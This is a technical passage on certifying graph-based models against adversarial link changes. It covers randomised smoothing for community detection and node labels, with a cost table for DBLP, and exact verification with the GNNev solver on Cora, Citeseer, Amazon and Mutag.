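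*Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents the first such guarantee for community detection. The tester picks a set of nodes and checks whether the detector puts them all in one community. To do this, the method makes many noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, every pair of nodes keeps its status, linked or unlinked, with probability β and otherwise switches. The detector runs on every copy, and the method returns the majority answer.

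If nearly all copies give the same answer, a few changed links can't reverse the majority. For small numbers of changes, the theorem reduces to a simple condition. Let q be an upper limit on the share of copies that give the minority answer. The answer is safe against any l link changes if

q < ½ ((1 − β)/β)ˡ,

provided βˡ is at least ½. The guarantee covers splitting attacks, which separate nodes that were together, and merging attacks, which join nodes that were apart. It applies to any detector, and Jia and colleagues tested it with Louvain on email, coauthor and Amazon networks. They also prove that no larger guarantee is possible without using some knowledge of the detector.

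The condition shows why the guarantees are small. The table applies it to a network the size of DBLP, with 5,304 authors and about 11 links each, and lists how many copies are needed for 99.9% confidence if every copy gives the same answer.

| β | Random links added per author | Copies for 1 change | Copies for 2 changes | Copies for 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 529 | 121 | 1,116 | about 10,000 |
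| 0.99 | 53 | 1,365 | about 135,000 | about 13 million |
| 0.999 | 5 | about 14,000 | about 14 million | about 14 billion |

With β = 0.9, few copies are enough, but each author has only about 10 remaining real links and more than 500 random ones, so a detector is unlikely to find the real communities. With β = 0.999, most of the structure survives, but guaranteeing robustness to even two changes takes millions of runs. Niu and colleagues allowed 100 changes on DBLP, far outside this range. In their comparison, randomised smoothing lowered M1 only from 6.06% to 5.73%, and M2 rose slightly.

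The guarantee also applies to one set of nodes at a time, and the answers for different sets may not form a consistent grouping. Suppose a third of the copies put a and b together and c apart, a third put b and c together and a apart, and a third put all three together. The majority puts a with b and b with c, but separates a from c. A platform that needs a complete list of communities would have to resolve such conflicts, and the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

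Gosch and colleagues applied a related method to node labels. It uses separate rates for the two kinds of noise, removing 60% of existing links and adding 1% of absent ones. In a test with 100,000 copies of Citeseer, their GPRGNN trained with caps gave 69.1% of nodes a correct label that was guaranteed against any three added links. For any five deletions, the figure was 69.8%. An ordinary GCN reached 1.7% and 4.8%.

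This is a large improvement, but the noisy copies keep little of the original graph's structure. Citeseer has 3,327 nodes with fewer than three links each on average, and in a noisy copy a typical node has about one genuine link and 33 random ones. A network that still gives the right label must be relying mainly on features. The guarantee is valid, but it is easiest to obtain for a model that makes little use of the graph.

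### Exact verification

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for the majority answer, with a small chance of error. Exact verification checks a trained network as it stands, without sampling. As a simplified example in the six-node graph, suppose a classifier puts a node on the right if its plain average is at least 0.5. Node c starts at 0.25. One change to its links can raise this to at most 0.4, by adding c–e or c–f, so its label cannot flip. Two changes can raise it to 0.5, which flips the label.

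A real network has several layers, and the number of possible graphs grows quickly. With 1,000 changeable links, there are about 500,000 ways to change two of them and eight trillion ways to change five. GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, avoids trying them one by one:

1. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network over all permitted changes.
2. It asks a constraint solver whether another class could match or beat the predicted one. At first it includes only the last layer and lets that layer's inputs take any values within their limits.
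3. If the solver finds this impossible, the label is safe and the work ends.
4. Otherwise, GNNev adds the layer before and asks again. If the answer is still yes once every layer is included, the solver has found a changed graph that alters the label.

Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks, giving each node or graph one processor core and 300 seconds. GNNev finished verifying every node in Cora within 40 seconds and every node in Citeseer within 120 when two link deletions were allowed and the network summed the values of each node's neighbours. On the larger Amazon and Yelp fraud datasets, they verified a random sample of 1,000 nodes. Networks that take the maximum of the neighbours' values became harder to verify once five changes were allowed.

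Added links are the main obstacle because computation time grows quickly with the number of changeable pairs. The tests therefore allowed only a few sampled additions for each node, and the resulting proofs don't cover an attacker who can link to any node. Liu and colleagues report that a newer verifier, Roblight, is faster, but it handles only link changes and doesn't produce a certificate that others can check.

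A failed verification can still be useful because it supplies a concrete example of a changed graph that fools the network. In GNNev's test on Amazon, the attacker could change only the length of a username, between 1 and 10 characters. This was enough to change the predictions for 29.1% of nodes in a network that averages the values of each node's neighbours. On Mutag, a collection of molecules, some of the changed graphs that fooled the network weren't valid molecules. A tester has to rule out changes that produce such graphs before treating the remaining examples as evidence of a practical weakness.

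GNNev also keeps the trained weights fixed, so its proofs cover evasion but not poisoning. A platform that retrains its community detector on every new version of the graph would need a different kind of proof. GNNev checks labels for nodes and whole graphs, but a test of hiding would have to check whether chosen people still share a community.
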